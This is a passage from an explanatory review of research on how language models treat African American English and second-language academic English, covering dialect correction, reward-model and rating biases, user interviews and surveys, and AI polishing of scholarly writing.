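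The raters flagged 35.2 percent of the original models' continuations as exaggerated, forced or stereotyped AAE, compared with 5.1 percent of the steered models' continuations. So the original models sometimes exaggerated the dialect instead of correcting it. An AAE writer using such a model for autocomplete could get standard English in one sentence and a caricature of AAE in the next.

Steering a model requires access to its internal state, which the developer of a commercial chatbot has but its users do not. The developer would have to decide when to steer the model, because some people who write to a chatbot in AAE want a cover letter in standard English.

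### From continuing a text to editing it

According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, models' preference for standard English matters most when they continue or edit people's text. The paper cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. Its experiments tested only continuation, which is close to what autocomplete does but differs importantly from editing.

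A model continuing a text has to predict the next words, but a model editing a text already has the writer's words and can copy them, which language models do readily. For example, a model asked to fix only the spelling of "Sue be singing" can repeat "singing" after "Sue be." Whether it does so depends on the request and on how it was trained to answer such requests, and neither plays much part in the continuation tests. A model could therefore favor standard endings in those tests and still leave AAE alone when it proofreads. A model that continues AAE well could also "correct" it, if it was trained to treat a request to improve a text as a request for standard English.

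The direct test would be to give models AAE texts with a few real typing errors, ask them to fix those errors, and count how many features of the dialect survive. When asked for professional text, five small models removed about half of the listed Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English expressions, so a similar result for AAE would not be surprising. It would still be a new finding, because the continuation figures don't measure how models edit AAE.

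The closest experiment with AAE involved translation on request. Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, collected 346 AAE texts from tweets, Reddit, song lyrics, interviews and focus groups, and had AAE speakers rewrite them in standard English. They then asked several models, including ChatGPT, to translate in both directions. The models had more trouble interpreting and producing AAE than standard English. In one text, the writer's head is gone since Red left, and that is "the only thing working." ChatGPT's AAE version begins "Since Red ain't around, my head ain't right" and ends with the only thing "keepin' me going." It added *ain't* twice and changed the meaning. The models in the study are now several generations old.

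### Training data and reward models

The simplest explanation for the preference is that models are trained on little African American English (AAE). Deas and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.07 percent of the documents in one widely used training collection reflect AAE. The reward model, which scores a language model's answers during preference training, may add to the effect.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on a benchmark of 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. They used programmed rules to convert the requests and answers into AAE, including some spellings based on pronunciation, and checked whether the models still scored the better answer higher. All 17 models did so less often in AAE, by about four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly scored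 a refusal above the answer "1234" when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored "1234" higher when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

A reward model that scores the wrong answer higher has failed to understand AAE. A reward model can also score an answer lower because it is in AAE, and this is the more likely source of pressure on writers. When the request was in AAE, all 17 models scored an answer in standard English higher than the same answer in AAE, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. Training a chatbot with such a reward model pushes it to answer AAE requests in standard English.

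This evidence is less certain because it relies on converted texts. AAE speakers who rated sentences with the respellings gave them only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have scored them lower for being stilted. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, or had written the AAE and translated it. Six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the AAE version higher, and two showed no significant difference. But these texts were mostly tweets, scored without any request, so they differ from the chatbot answers that reward models normally score. The results don't show whether reward models score AAE lower in general, or only artificial AAE in a chatbot's answers.

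They also cannot show how much of the preference for standard English comes from preference training. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested only models that had already been through it. Kou and colleagues found that preference training favored British or Australian spelling over Singlish, which suggests that it contributes. Comparing one model's AAE continuations before and after preference training would measure its effect more directly.

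### Judgments about the people who write AAE

Researchers can use the same probabilities to measure what a model associates with a dialect's speakers. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched guise, the method King used with listeners, to language models. They gave models pairs of texts in AAE and standard English and compared how probable various adjectives were as descriptions of each text's writer. Most of the models associated AAE with traits more negative than any recorded in surveys of Americans' stereotypes about African Americans since the 1930s. The associations were much more favorable when the researchers named the group openly. Larger models were no less prejudiced, and training on human feedback widened the gap between what models associated with the dialect and what they would say about the group.

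Later studies have found the same prejudice, but their estimates of its size differ. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits from 1 to 5. When the models rated each tweet alone, they rated the standard versions as more articulate, with effect sizes of about 0.6 to 0.7, but the effect sizes for determination were below 0.2. When the models saw both versions together, the gaps mostly widened, and DeepSeek-V3's grew by about half on average. Naming the dialects in the request often widened the side-by-side gaps further. This conflicts with the earlier finding that open mention makes models more favorable, possibly because the earlier work named a group of people rather than a dialect.

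The effects differ by trait. The models were rating the tweets' content, and even a reader with no opinion of the author may rate a tweet with unconventional spelling as less articulate. Lower ratings for intelligence and politeness are harder to excuse, because the two versions of each tweet express the same thing. The researchers also tried retraining a Llama model to give both versions the same scores. This shrank the gap for about half the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but it widened the gap for others and gave mixed results when the model saw both versions side by side.

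Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found much smaller effects. They tested ten open models on adjectives that a landlord, neighbor or roommate might use, with 260 tweets in four varieties of English. AAE made negative adjectives about 17 percent more probable on average, an effect size of 0.18. The dialect effects were only modestly larger than the effects of changing a trivial detail, such as whether a person likes red or blue. For roommates, AAE made both *dirty* and *clean* more probable. A clear stereotype would raise one and lower the other, so part of the effect may be a general response to unusual text.

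Abdullah and Orji's results for Nigeria suggest that prestige matters as well as race. Models linked Nigerian Pidgin with negative adjectives, but they linked standard Nigerian English with fewer negative adjectives than they did standard American English. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, which makes the comparison less reliable. Abdullah and Orji also report a correlation of 0.92 between how hard a variety is for the models to predict and how negatively they judge it. The AAE tweets were harder to predict, with an average perplexity of 243, compared with 71 for the standard versions. The correlation rests on four points, one for each variety, so it can only suggest that unfamiliarity and prejudice go together.

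These experiments measured associations and ratings, so they do not show that a company's software would reject an AAE writer. That depends on how the company uses the model. The results still give writers a reason to standardize their text if they expect a model to read it.

### Less accurate answers to questions in AAE

Chatbot users have a more immediate reason to switch to standard English if it gets them better answers. Lin and colleagues hired AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning, and gave both versions to models available in late 2024. On average, the models solved 59.7 percent of the problems in standard English and 52.9 percent of those in AAE. The gap was statistically significant for nearly every model.

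For some models, one kind of task accounts for much of the gap. GPT-4o's score fell from 83.2 to 71.6 percent, and about four fifths of that drop came from planning problems, where its score fell from 78.3 to 31.2 percent. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step, its overall gap shrank to about four points. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, had the smallest significant gap, at 2.6 points. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in working out what unfamiliar phrasing means, and that models can often do this if they reason first.

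Rare spellings alone do not explain the gap. When Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the standard problems, the text became harder to predict, but the larger models still lost less accuracy than they did on AAE. Adding AAE grammar by rule also reduced accuracy less than the speakers' own rewrites did. The researchers attribute part of the remaining difference to ordinary phrases that they call conversational norms of the dialect, such as *wrap it up* where the original problem had *encode the answer*. But "wrap it up" is also less specific, so some rewrites may have been harder for any reader.

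Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with exam questions. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, they used a language model to convert multiple-choice questions into AAE and tested seven models. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 71.1 percent in social science and from 80.4 to 68.7 percent in the humanities, but only from 63.8 to 62.0 percent on logic puzzles. When the researchers converted the questions back to standard English to check them, 93.7 percent kept their meaning, so changes in meaning among the rest could account for part of the drop.

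All seven models also explained their answers more simply when questions were in AAE, as measured by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 40.5 to 48.5 on a scale where 100 is easiest to read. A student who asks a question in AAE is not asking for a simpler answer, though plainer explanations may suit many readers, including those who write standard English.

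A person who notices these differences can get better results by writing to the chatbot in standard English, and Mire and colleagues cite research in which AAE speakers described doing so. This code-switching can leave an editing tool with no dialect to preserve. None of these accuracy tests covers the leading models of 2026, and o1's small gap suggests that the benefit of switching may have shrunk.

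## What Black American writers say about writing tools

Tests of language models can show that a tool leans toward standard English, but not whether its users mind. For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans about autocorrect, grammar checkers and chatbots, then watched them try two of these tools.

In a video call, each participant spent three minutes typing a piece of gossip into Google Docs as if texting a best friend. They were encouraged to use slang and told not to correct their mistakes. The participant and interviewer then discussed how Google Docs had handled the text. Next, the interviewer pasted the story into ChatGPT and asked for ten more sentences in the same tone and vernacular.

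### The red line

Names came up repeatedly. One graduate student said his word processor marks his middle name as a spelling mistake. Another said of the red line under her own name and other Black people's names, "I hate it, absolutely hate it." A portfolio manager expected *fleek*, as in "on fleek" (exactly right), to bring up "Did you mean flake?" She thought the tools missed such expressions because "it wasn't built for us."

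Software drew that line long before language models existed. A traditional spelling checker marks any word not on its stored list and suggests listed words with similar spellings, which is how *fleek* leads to *flake*. Microsoft Word began doing this as people typed in 1995, and two years later it added a green line for grammar. Grammar checkers then relied on handwritten rules. One rule requires a present-tense verb to end in *-s* after *he* or *she*, so "she walk" gets a line. That rule fits standard English but not AAE, which regularly omits the *-s*. This could happen without the programmers thinking AAE inferior, because they only had to choose one grammar for American English. Word's language menu offered British and Australian English but not AAE.

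A writer can remove the underline from a name by adding it to the program's dictionary. To remove a grammar underline, the writer has to switch off the whole rule and then loses its help with a cover letter. Autocorrect goes further by replacing words without the writer's approval. A systems administrator said that it changes her slang until the message makes no sense. Another participant had tried to teach her phone her vocabulary and wished it would "just let me type how I type."

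Most of the paper's examples involve vocabulary rather than grammar. A checker with an old word list will flag new slang no matter who uses it, and rare surnames of any origin. Participants believed that checkers seldom underline names common among White people. This is plausible if the list was made from frequent names, but the researchers did not test it. They also did not count how many of the marks in Google Docs were for AAE, how many for slang and how many for typing errors.

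Participants took a red line under a word as a judgment, much like a teacher's red ink, though it means only that the word isn't on the program's list. One said the tools make Black people feel that "we don't use proper English." Another asked, "it's incorrect to who?", which is close to Milroy's question about where the standard comes from. The line also appears in private conversations, where people would normally stop managing the impression they make. One woman said the tools were forcing her to "uncode" switch in personal messages, apparently meaning that she had to leave her own way of writing even among friends.

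People who use speech recognition describe something similar. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) studied speakers in four American communities and found that African American and Native American speakers were the most aware of a burden to code-switch. African American speakers were also among those who talked of giving up technology that disappointed them. The 13 people interviewed about writing tools were frequent users, so those interviews would have missed anyone who had already quit.

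### Sounding professional

Many of the same participants valued the tools for work. A business analyst said the tools help Black people communicate confidently with people around the world. A graduate student thought they could help an applicant get a "foot through the door" by writing an email that gets past automated screening. Her parents, who learned English as a second language, dictate messages to business vendors and use the underlining to catch words the software mistranscribed because of their accents.

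The portfolio manager who had complained about *fleek* described going to Grammarly to sound more intelligent: "now you sound like an American person, or like a Caucasian person." She added that she does not equate the two, though she thinks some people do. For her, the same edit was both a practical gain and a move toward Whiteness, which helps explain why participants could resent these tools and keep using them. Another participant suggested separate modes for creative and academic writing, then had second thoughts because calling standard English "academic" would still exclude everyone else.

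### Why the imitation felt wrong

ChatGPT's attempts at AAE troubled some participants more than its corrections did. One participant's text about a rumor that a young rapper had died contained typing errors, stretched-out words and the phrase "a lil sus." ChatGPT continued it in four tidy paragraphs that kept the subject but added expressions associated with Black speech, some of them decades old. It wrote "it ain't that simple," offered "the 411" on an actor's health and advised a friend to "stay woke."

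A graduate student in informatics said that ChatGPT's continuation of her story seemed to draw on "old 70's movies where Black people were in it," and called it "almost disrespectful." She thought the model used slang badly, but she also objected to its using the slang at all, because the language belonged to her and her community. "I can't identify with ChatGPT like that," she said, and she felt that it was making assumptions about her. A better imitation would address her complaint about quality, but it might make the assumptions feel worse.

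Others disagreed. One woman gave ChatGPT an "A for effort," though she would not have written that way herself. Two men thought a tool able to write AAE would include more people, and the informatics student herself wanted Black language represented if developers could avoid stereotypes. But when another man, at home, had asked ChatGPT to write a conversation between himself and someone else, it began "Hey, dude." He corrected it several times without getting anything that sounded like his community.

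Experiments with other models suggest why models either use too little African American English (AAE) or stereotype it. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, had small commercial models continue 100 excerpts from recorded conversations between AAE speakers. All of the models used less AAE than the speakers. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on was the best at recognizing AAE grammar but used it the least. De Timmerman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which telling a model to match a user's dialect increased stereotyping.

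Spelling is part of that problem. Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, had three models convert a chatbot's replies into AAE at three strengths. The most common changes were respellings that imitate pronunciation, averaging more than three per reply at the highest strength. Almost nobody's pronunciation matches standard spelling, so writing out one group's accent makes that group look odd. AAE speakers who judged the finished conversations often rated the AAE text chatbots below the standard one. But they liked a spoken chatbot that combined an African American voice with light use of AAE, perhaps because a voice can convey an accent without strange spellings.

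Thirteen interviews can show that people have these reactions and how they explain them, but not how common the reactions are. Even a random sample of 13 would miss a view held by one person in twenty about half the time (0.95^13 ≈ 0.51). Basoah and colleagues instead recruited through the lead author's social media, group chats and university channels. Ten of the 13 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, all but one were under 35, and several were studying computing. Interviewers asked them to describe Black American culture before asking how well the tools fit it, which may have encouraged criticism. The rumor about the rapper dates from 2023, so the version of ChatGPT participants saw is now several generations old.

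### When people want a model to use AAE

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black Americans familiar with AAE. For each of seven settings, respondents chose whether the software should always use standard English, always use AAE, let the user switch, or detect the user's variety and adapt. They could also say they had no preference. The table shows how many people chose each answer.

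| Setting | Always standard | Always AAE | User switches | Software adapts | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email autocomplete | 72 | 5 | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Text-message autocomplete | 22 | 7 | 34 | 34 | 7 |
| Customer service chatbot | 43 | 12 | 22 | 16 | 11 |
| Teaching avatar | 40 | 8 | 36 | 12 | 8 |
| Assistant for work | 35 | 7 | 39 | 14 | 9 |
| Personal assistant | 30 | 13 | 35 | 21 | 5 |
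| Household assistant | 27 | 20 | 32 | 15 | 10 |

Only the two autocomplete rows concern text that people send under their own names, and they differ the most. For email, 69 percent of respondents wanted only standard English, while for text messages, 72 percent wanted AAE to be at least possible. With a sample of 104, the margin of error is nine or ten points, so that contrast is far too large to be chance, but the small lead for letting users switch in a work assistant could easily be chance. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that Black Americans want the choice. That fits most of the settings, but for email most respondents preferred standard English all the time to being able to switch.

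The survey included no questions about correction. Someone who wants suggestions in standard English for an email may still object to a tool that underlines her name as an error or rewrites a sentence she deliberately wrote in AAE.

The researchers also tested how convincing models' AAE is. They recruited 228 Black Americans to judge continuations of interview transcripts and tweets without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The researchers had instructed the models, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral, to write AAE and given them several real examples. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), annotators mostly disagreed that the models' continuations of the interviews sounded like mockery. The averages ran from −0.46 to −0.74, compared with −0.88 for the speakers' real words, and the differences were not statistically significant. Llama's tweets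 seemed more like mockery, averaging 0.14 compared with −0.79 for the real ones.

Sandoval and colleagues found this encouraging because the models did about as well as people. But annotators found far more AAE features in GPT-4o mini's continuations of the interviews (1.18) than in the speakers' own words (0.18), and exaggerating a speaker's dialect can be a form of caricature. Averages can also hide bad cases. In one Mixtral continuation, the interviewee says that it became "real hard fo' me tuh concentrate, ya feel me?", and an annotator gave that passage the strongest possible rating for mockery.

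The annotators also mostly disagreed that they would be offended if a chatbot said such things, so the informatics student's objection on principle may not be widespread. However, the annotators were reading a stranger's interview, while she was reading a machine's continuation of her own message, which is closer to using a writing assistant.

### An experiment on trust

People's choices can differ from their survey answers. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 Black Americans who said they often used AAE. Each watched two short videos and answered ten hard questions about each, such as what color watch a woman was wearing. For one video, a simulated chatbot offered the start of an answer in standard English, such as "Of course, I think it's." For the other, it used AAE, such as "Fa sho, I feel like it's." The chatbot never showed the answer itself,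 so participants had only its wording to help them choose between using its answer and working it out themselves.

The researchers analyzed responses from the 399 people who thought the AAE chatbot definitely used AAE and the standard English chatbot did not use it at all. These participants accepted 72 percent of the offers in standard English and 68 percent of those in AAE, a very small effect (*d* = 0.12). They also trusted the standard chatbot more, were more satisfied with it and found it less frustrating, with effect sizes of about 0.2. When they had to pick one, 70 percent picked the standard chatbot. In a parallel experiment with users of queer slang, preferences split almost evenly, so a dislike of informal chatbots does not fully explain the AAE result.

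The quality of the AAE weakens the result. GPT-4 translated the phrases into AAE, and the researchers kept those that at least four of five online raters identified as AAE. The raters could be of any background, and they judged which dialect a phrase resembled, not whether a speaker would use it. This method favors phrases that sound stereotypically Black. One that passed, "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be," opened the answer to the question about the watch, but the habitual *be* doesn't fit a question about one watch in one video. Participants who preferred standard English to this imitation might not have preferred it to AAE written by a speaker.

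Some of their comments match the interviews. One participant disliked the idea of a chatbot using AAE, especially if the programmer wasn't Black, and another said it "sounds like a joke." Basoah and colleagues attribute the preference mainly to the model's failure to use AAE naturally and respectfully. Their tallies fit another explanation at least as well, which is that many participants may simply have thought standard English suited a factual question, as most of the survey's respondents thought it suited email. They labeled 3.4 percent of comments as calling the AAE chatbot unnatural and 1.4 percent as calling it disrespectful, but 15.6 percent as finding the standard chatbot easy to understand and 11.6 percent as noting its formality. More people said the AAE chatbot resonated with them (8.8 percent) than found it unnatural. A few criticized AAE itself, including one who said the AAE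 chatbot sounded as if it didn't know "proper English."

The experiment and the survey are large enough to measure preferences, but their samples, like the interviews, skew young and educated. About 62 percent of the 399 people in the experiment were under 35, and 71 percent had or were pursuing at least a bachelor's degree. The survey's respondents averaged 34 years old, and 81 of the 104 had attended at least some college. Both groups came from Prolific, so they were used to working online. In the Pew survey, Black college graduates felt more need to code-switch than other Black adults did, so these samples probably include an unusual number of people practiced at it, who know how a professional email should sound and can tell when a tool overcorrects one. People with less schooling in standard English might value the help more, or have much more of their writing flagged.

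## Polishing academic English written in a second language

People who learned English as a second language usually want more correction than speakers of African American English or Indian English do. An Indian manager who writes "do the needful" follows a norm that millions of colleagues share, but a student who writes "most of learners searches online method" isn't following any such norm and would almost certainly like to know that it should be *most learners search*. Linguists call the student's variety learner English. It differs from standard English partly because of the writer's first language and partly because the writer hasn't mastered some rules yet, and the differences change as the writer improves.

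The two are hard to separate in practice. That sentence comes from an essay by a student whose first language is Hindi, in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026). The student also often opens sentences with "As we know," which fits habits linguists have described in Indian English. Experienced writers mix the two as well. Iker Erdocia, one of the sociolinguists in the discussion that Ugwuanyi and colleagues published, says reviewers notice oddities in his manuscripts, some of which are unintended influences from Spanish, his first language, and others deliberate choices. A tool that has only the text cannot easily distinguish them.

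### Questions, pronouns and hedges

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *The Cost of Perfect English*, studied what heavy editing removes besides errors. They used 106 argumentative essays from a public collection of Asian learners' writing, all by university students in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. All the students were at B2, upper-intermediate on a European scale from A1 to C2. Half wrote about part-time jobs for students and half about banning smoking in public places.

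GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen-2.5-Max each edited every essay. The request was to act as a professional academic editor, polish the essay "comprehensively," and meet "the standards of elite American/British academic discourse" without adding arguments. A script then counted hedges such as *may* and *perhaps*, which soften a claim; boosters such as *undoubtedly*, which strengthen it; and engagement pronouns such as *we* and *you* and rhetorical questions, which both involve the reader. The table gives the averages per 1,000 words.

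| Version | Hedges | Boosters | Engagement pronouns | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' essays | 7.97 | 9.26 | 17.16 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | 7.88 | 7.21 | 1.92 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 3.98 | 4.91 | 4.55 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.68 | 8.59 | 2.72 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5-Max | 6.50 | 7.36 | 3.77 | 0.72 |

All four models removed between 73 and 89 percent of the engagement pronouns. The models differed more on hedging. Gemini halved it, GPT-4o hardly changed it and DeepSeek added a little. Gemini also cut boosters nearly in half, so its versions were both less tentative and less emphatic. The counts are rough because the script treats *must* as a booster even when it expresses duty rather than certainty, as in "smokers must go outside."

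One student opened by asking whether restaurants should ban smoking, then wrote "I hate them who smoke at the restaurant" and "I think it is an irresponsible behavior." GPT-4o replaced the question with a statement that the issue "has sparked considerable debate," and replaced the student's hatred with the claim that secondhand smoke is "universally acknowledged as a severe health hazard." Correcting only the grammar would have produced "I hate people who smoke in restaurants" and "I think it is irresponsible," which keep the anger and present the opinion as the student's own.

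Liu and Zhu see the questions and pronouns as a culturally shaped way of building solidarity with readers. They had no essays by native speakers of the same age, who may address the reader just as often, so they cannot show that the models removed anything specifically Chinese. Many American teachers would also cross out "I hate" in an academic essay. The request for elite academic discourse encouraged these changes, and Liu and Zhu acknowledge that a neutral request might have produced different results.

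They also argue that the models erased differences between students, because the standard deviation of every marker fell. For engagement pronouns it fell from 22.86 to 5.58 in GPT-4o's versions. But the average also fell, from 17.16 to 1.92, and because counts cannot go below zero, the standard deviation tends to shrink with the average. Relative to the average, it more than doubled, from 1.3 to 2.9. The hedges are better evidence for their claim. GPT-4o's average stayed almost the same, yet the standard deviation fell from 8.62 to 5.83, so the students' use of hedges did become more alike.

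### Correcting errors and rewriting

Uluslu and colleagues compared light and heavy edits of the same essays using native language identification, in which a program predicts an author's first language from a text. People who share a first language tend to share habits in English. For example, Japanese has no articles, so Japanese writers often leave out *the*. If the program still predicts correctly after an edit, the edit has left some of those habits in place.

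The researchers used 450 essays averaging 193 words, 50 each by speakers of Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Spanish and Turkish. They hid the names of people and places, then asked GPT-4o to choose among the nine languages and "other." They repeated the question with the options in three different orders and combined the answers. Always choosing the same language would give the right answer for 11 percent of the essays. They also gave Qwen3.6-Plus the same test as a check.

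Each essay came in five versions. The first was the original. In the second, human experts made only the corrections that grammar required, and in the third, a specialized program tried to do the same. GPT-4o mini produced the other two, one from the request "Improve my English grammar and fix my errors" and one from a request to make the text sound natural and fluent while preserving meaning and tone. The table shows how often each identifier identified the right language, with part of the Hindi-speaking student's sentence in each version.

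| Version | Example | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "most of learners searches online method" | 88.9% | 75.6% |
| Experts' minimal correction | "most learners search for an online method" | 85.1% | 65.6% |
| Program's minimal correction | same as the experts' | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, fixing grammar | "most learners look for online methods" | 64.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, rewriting | "most turn to online methods" | 28.7% | 25.3% |

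Removing the errors lowered GPT-4o's score by only about four points, so it must have recognized most writers by something else, such as their choice of phrases or the way they introduced a point. Asking GPT-4o mini to fix the grammar lowered the score by 24 points, because the model changed much more than grammar. On average, its versions differed from the experts' corrections by about 26 words per 100, while the learners' uncorrected essays differed from them by only 13. Malik and Awan found a similar contrast between correcting and rewriting blog posts.

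The rewrites kept some clues to the writers' first languages. GPT-4o still identified 48 percent of the Spanish speakers, though partly because it tended to answer "Spanish" when unsure. It identified 46 percent of the Hindi speakers and 40 percent of the Chinese speakers, perhaps from anecdotes and cultural details that survived. It averaged about 21 percent for the other six languages.

Writers don't have to reveal their first language, and those who expect prejudice may be glad to hide it. Low accuracy in a test that identifies writers' first language from edited text therefore doesn't prove that the editing harmed them. The test is more useful for showing how much an edit changed beyond correcting errors, which a learner may be unable to judge.

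Minimal correction can leave a sentence unclear. The Hindi-speaking student also wrote that English as a secondary language "is known as across word," and the specialized program left that phrase alone. When correcting the grammar, GPT-4o mini wrote that English "is referred to as a foreign language" where it is not the first language. That is readable, but the student may have meant that people across the world know English as a second language. A tutor would ask the student, but a program that returns only the corrected text must either leave the sentence unclear or guess.

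### Papers before and after ChatGPT

Researchers who publish in English are usually well past this stage, and editors have often gone over their prose. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* ("L1" means first language), Utami and Sasano (2026) applied the identification test to 1,200 abstracts from computational linguistics conferences. The abstracts came from three periods: up to 2015, 2016 to 2022, and 2023 to 2025. Each period had 50 abstracts from each of eight groups of authors (American, British, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean). They inferred the group from names and institutions, and kept a paper only if its first, second and last authors all appeared to be from the same country.

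They then trained two open models on 1,600 other abstracts to identify the group. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Qwen3 was right for 72.8 percent of the oldest abstracts, 65.0 percent of the middle ones and 63.3 percent of the newest. Gemma 3 was right for 71.8, 62.8 and 59.0 percent. For both models, the larger drop came before ChatGPT, and the later drop was small enough to be due to chance.

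Utami and Sasano connect the earlier fall with neural machine translation, which Google introduced in 2016. They cannot date the fall that precisely from their data, because a gradual change over the previous decade would produce the same numbers. Topics also changed, and the researchers do not know which authors used any tool. Still, the result shows that these abstracts were losing traces of their authors' first languages before chatbots could have had any effect.

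Of the nine features of grammar and style that Utami and Sasano tracked, three changed most after 2022. French, German and Italian authors used *a*, *an* and *the* much less often, falling toward the lower rates of East Asian authors. Chinese and Korean authors used more subordinate clauses, approaching European levels, and the share of content words rose in every group. Utami and Sasano conclude that authors are moving toward a register that language models tend to produce, which is not simply native English.

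The commercial models that van Nuenen tested also cut function words, but Shan and colleagues found the opposite in open models. Utami and Sasano did not measure these features in text written by models. The link to models is therefore an inference. Some of Utami and Sasano's evidence also points toward American English. Gemma recognized 26 of 50 British abstracts from the first period but only 8 of 50 from the last, and mostly mistook the rest for American.

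The program's other mistakes suggest a shared style that is not especially American. Qwen3 recognized 49 of the 50 newest Korean abstracts, but its precision implies that it labeled about 106 of the 400 abstracts from that period Korean. Perhaps the Korean papers it had trained on were mostly recent, so it learned to mistake a recent style for a Korean one. Gemma recognized 39 of 50 Japanese authors in the first period and 17 of 50 in the last, while its results for Chinese authors barely changed (45 and 46 of 50). Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers use Chinese models, which may normalize English differently, but they have no record of which authors used which models.

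The researchers also had three models edit all the abstracts, using three requests that ranged from proofreading to full rewriting. Accuracy on the oldest abstracts fell from about 72 percent to between 38 and 57 percent, depending on the models involved. This drop was larger than the one between the first and last periods. Real authors edit selectively, so it is closer to an upper limit than a prediction. The results are averaged over the three requests, so they don't show whether proofreading had a smaller effect than rewriting.

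*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, measured movement toward American writing directly. It analyzed 5.65 million articles from 2021 to 2024 with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. It computed the semantic similarity of each title and abstract to those of American papers from the same field and year. It counted an article as AI-assisted if it contained a word from a list of words typical of chatbots, such as *delve*, whose use in that field had at least quadrupled.

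By 2024, the AI-assisted articles had gained about 0.004 in similarity relative to the others, roughly an eighth of a standard deviation (the average score was 0.82 and the standard deviation 0.03). The gain was slightly larger for countries whose languages are far from English. The pattern held when the researchers compared the articles only with American papers from 2021, so the articles moved toward American writing as it was before ChatGPT. But the shift is tiny, and topic also affects the score. A shift this small is compatible with the other changes that Utami and Sasano found.

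### Publishing more papers

*Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) notes that most scientists who publish are not native speakers of English, yet most indexed papers are in English. Many of these scientists used to pay for professional editing, and they adopted chatbots quickly. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimates that between 2021 and 2024 the share of AI-generated sentences in biomedical papers rose from 3.8 to 19.3 percent in non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7 to 17.1 percent in English-speaking ones. Since ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, the starting figures are probably mostly false positives, and the increases are more informative than the levels.

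Researchers who appear to use AI increase their output substantially, especially if they work outside the English-speaking world. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review. After a researcher's first abstract with signs of AI assistance, output rose by 43 to 89 percent for people with Asian names at Asian institutions, depending on the archive, and by 24 to 46 percent for people with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

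Because the number of preprints could rise without journals accepting more of them, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch counted peer-reviewed articles by 107,418 social scientists in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025, updated October 2026). They labeled people as AI-assisted writers if words typical of chatbots became more common in their titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release, and matched them with similar researchers whose writing showed no such change. In 2025, AI-assisted writers in countries linguistically distant from English, such as China and Japan, published 97 percent more than expected from the comparison group, while those in English-speaking countries published 57 percent more. The average rank of the journals also rose by about 2 percent for the first group and did not change significantly for the second.

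The matched researchers averaged only 0.64 articles in 2022, so the overall gain of 72 percent comes to about half an article a year. The method probably also exaggerates the gain, because people who publish more have more abstracts in which a chatbot word can appear, and so are more likely to be classified as AI users. Classifying people by their single-authored papers alone reduced the overall gain to 52 percent. Kusumegi and colleagues likewise acknowledge that people may adopt AI when they are already being productive. These problems should affect both language groups, so the gap between 97 and 57 percent is better evidence than either number.

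A larger percentage gain does not necessarily let second-language researchers catch up. If one person publishes two papers a year and another publishes one, gains of 57 and 97 percent raise their output to 3.14 and 1.97 papers, and the gap grows from 1 to 1.17. This may help explain Kwon and Yang's finding, described in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026), that the growth in computer science publications after ChatGPT did not close the gap in output between native and non-native speakers.

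Polishing may account for some of the gains. Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025), in *Bridging Language Barriers*, found that native and non-native speakers' vocabularies became more similar in variety. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) reports that non-native authors whose vocabulary grew more complex also improved their output relative to native speakers. It also found that scientific prose was becoming harder for non-specialists to understand. A style that helps a paper get past reviewers can therefore make it harder for a nurse or a teacher to read, including one reading in a second language.

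### What journals ask for

Sociolinguists in the World Englishes discussion see both wider access and narrower norms. Erdocia grants that AI tools help early-career and multilingual researchers, particularly those whose institutions offer little support, but is "agnostic" about claims that the tools democratize publishing. Maria Kuteeva, a journal editor, sees fewer manuscripts that need to be returned for language checks, but many more submissions in correct English without better research, which makes editors' work harder. Christian Mair thinks the writing has improved, though some of it is padded. He suspects that scholars in many countries suffer more from a lack of access to recent research, which polishing does not fix.

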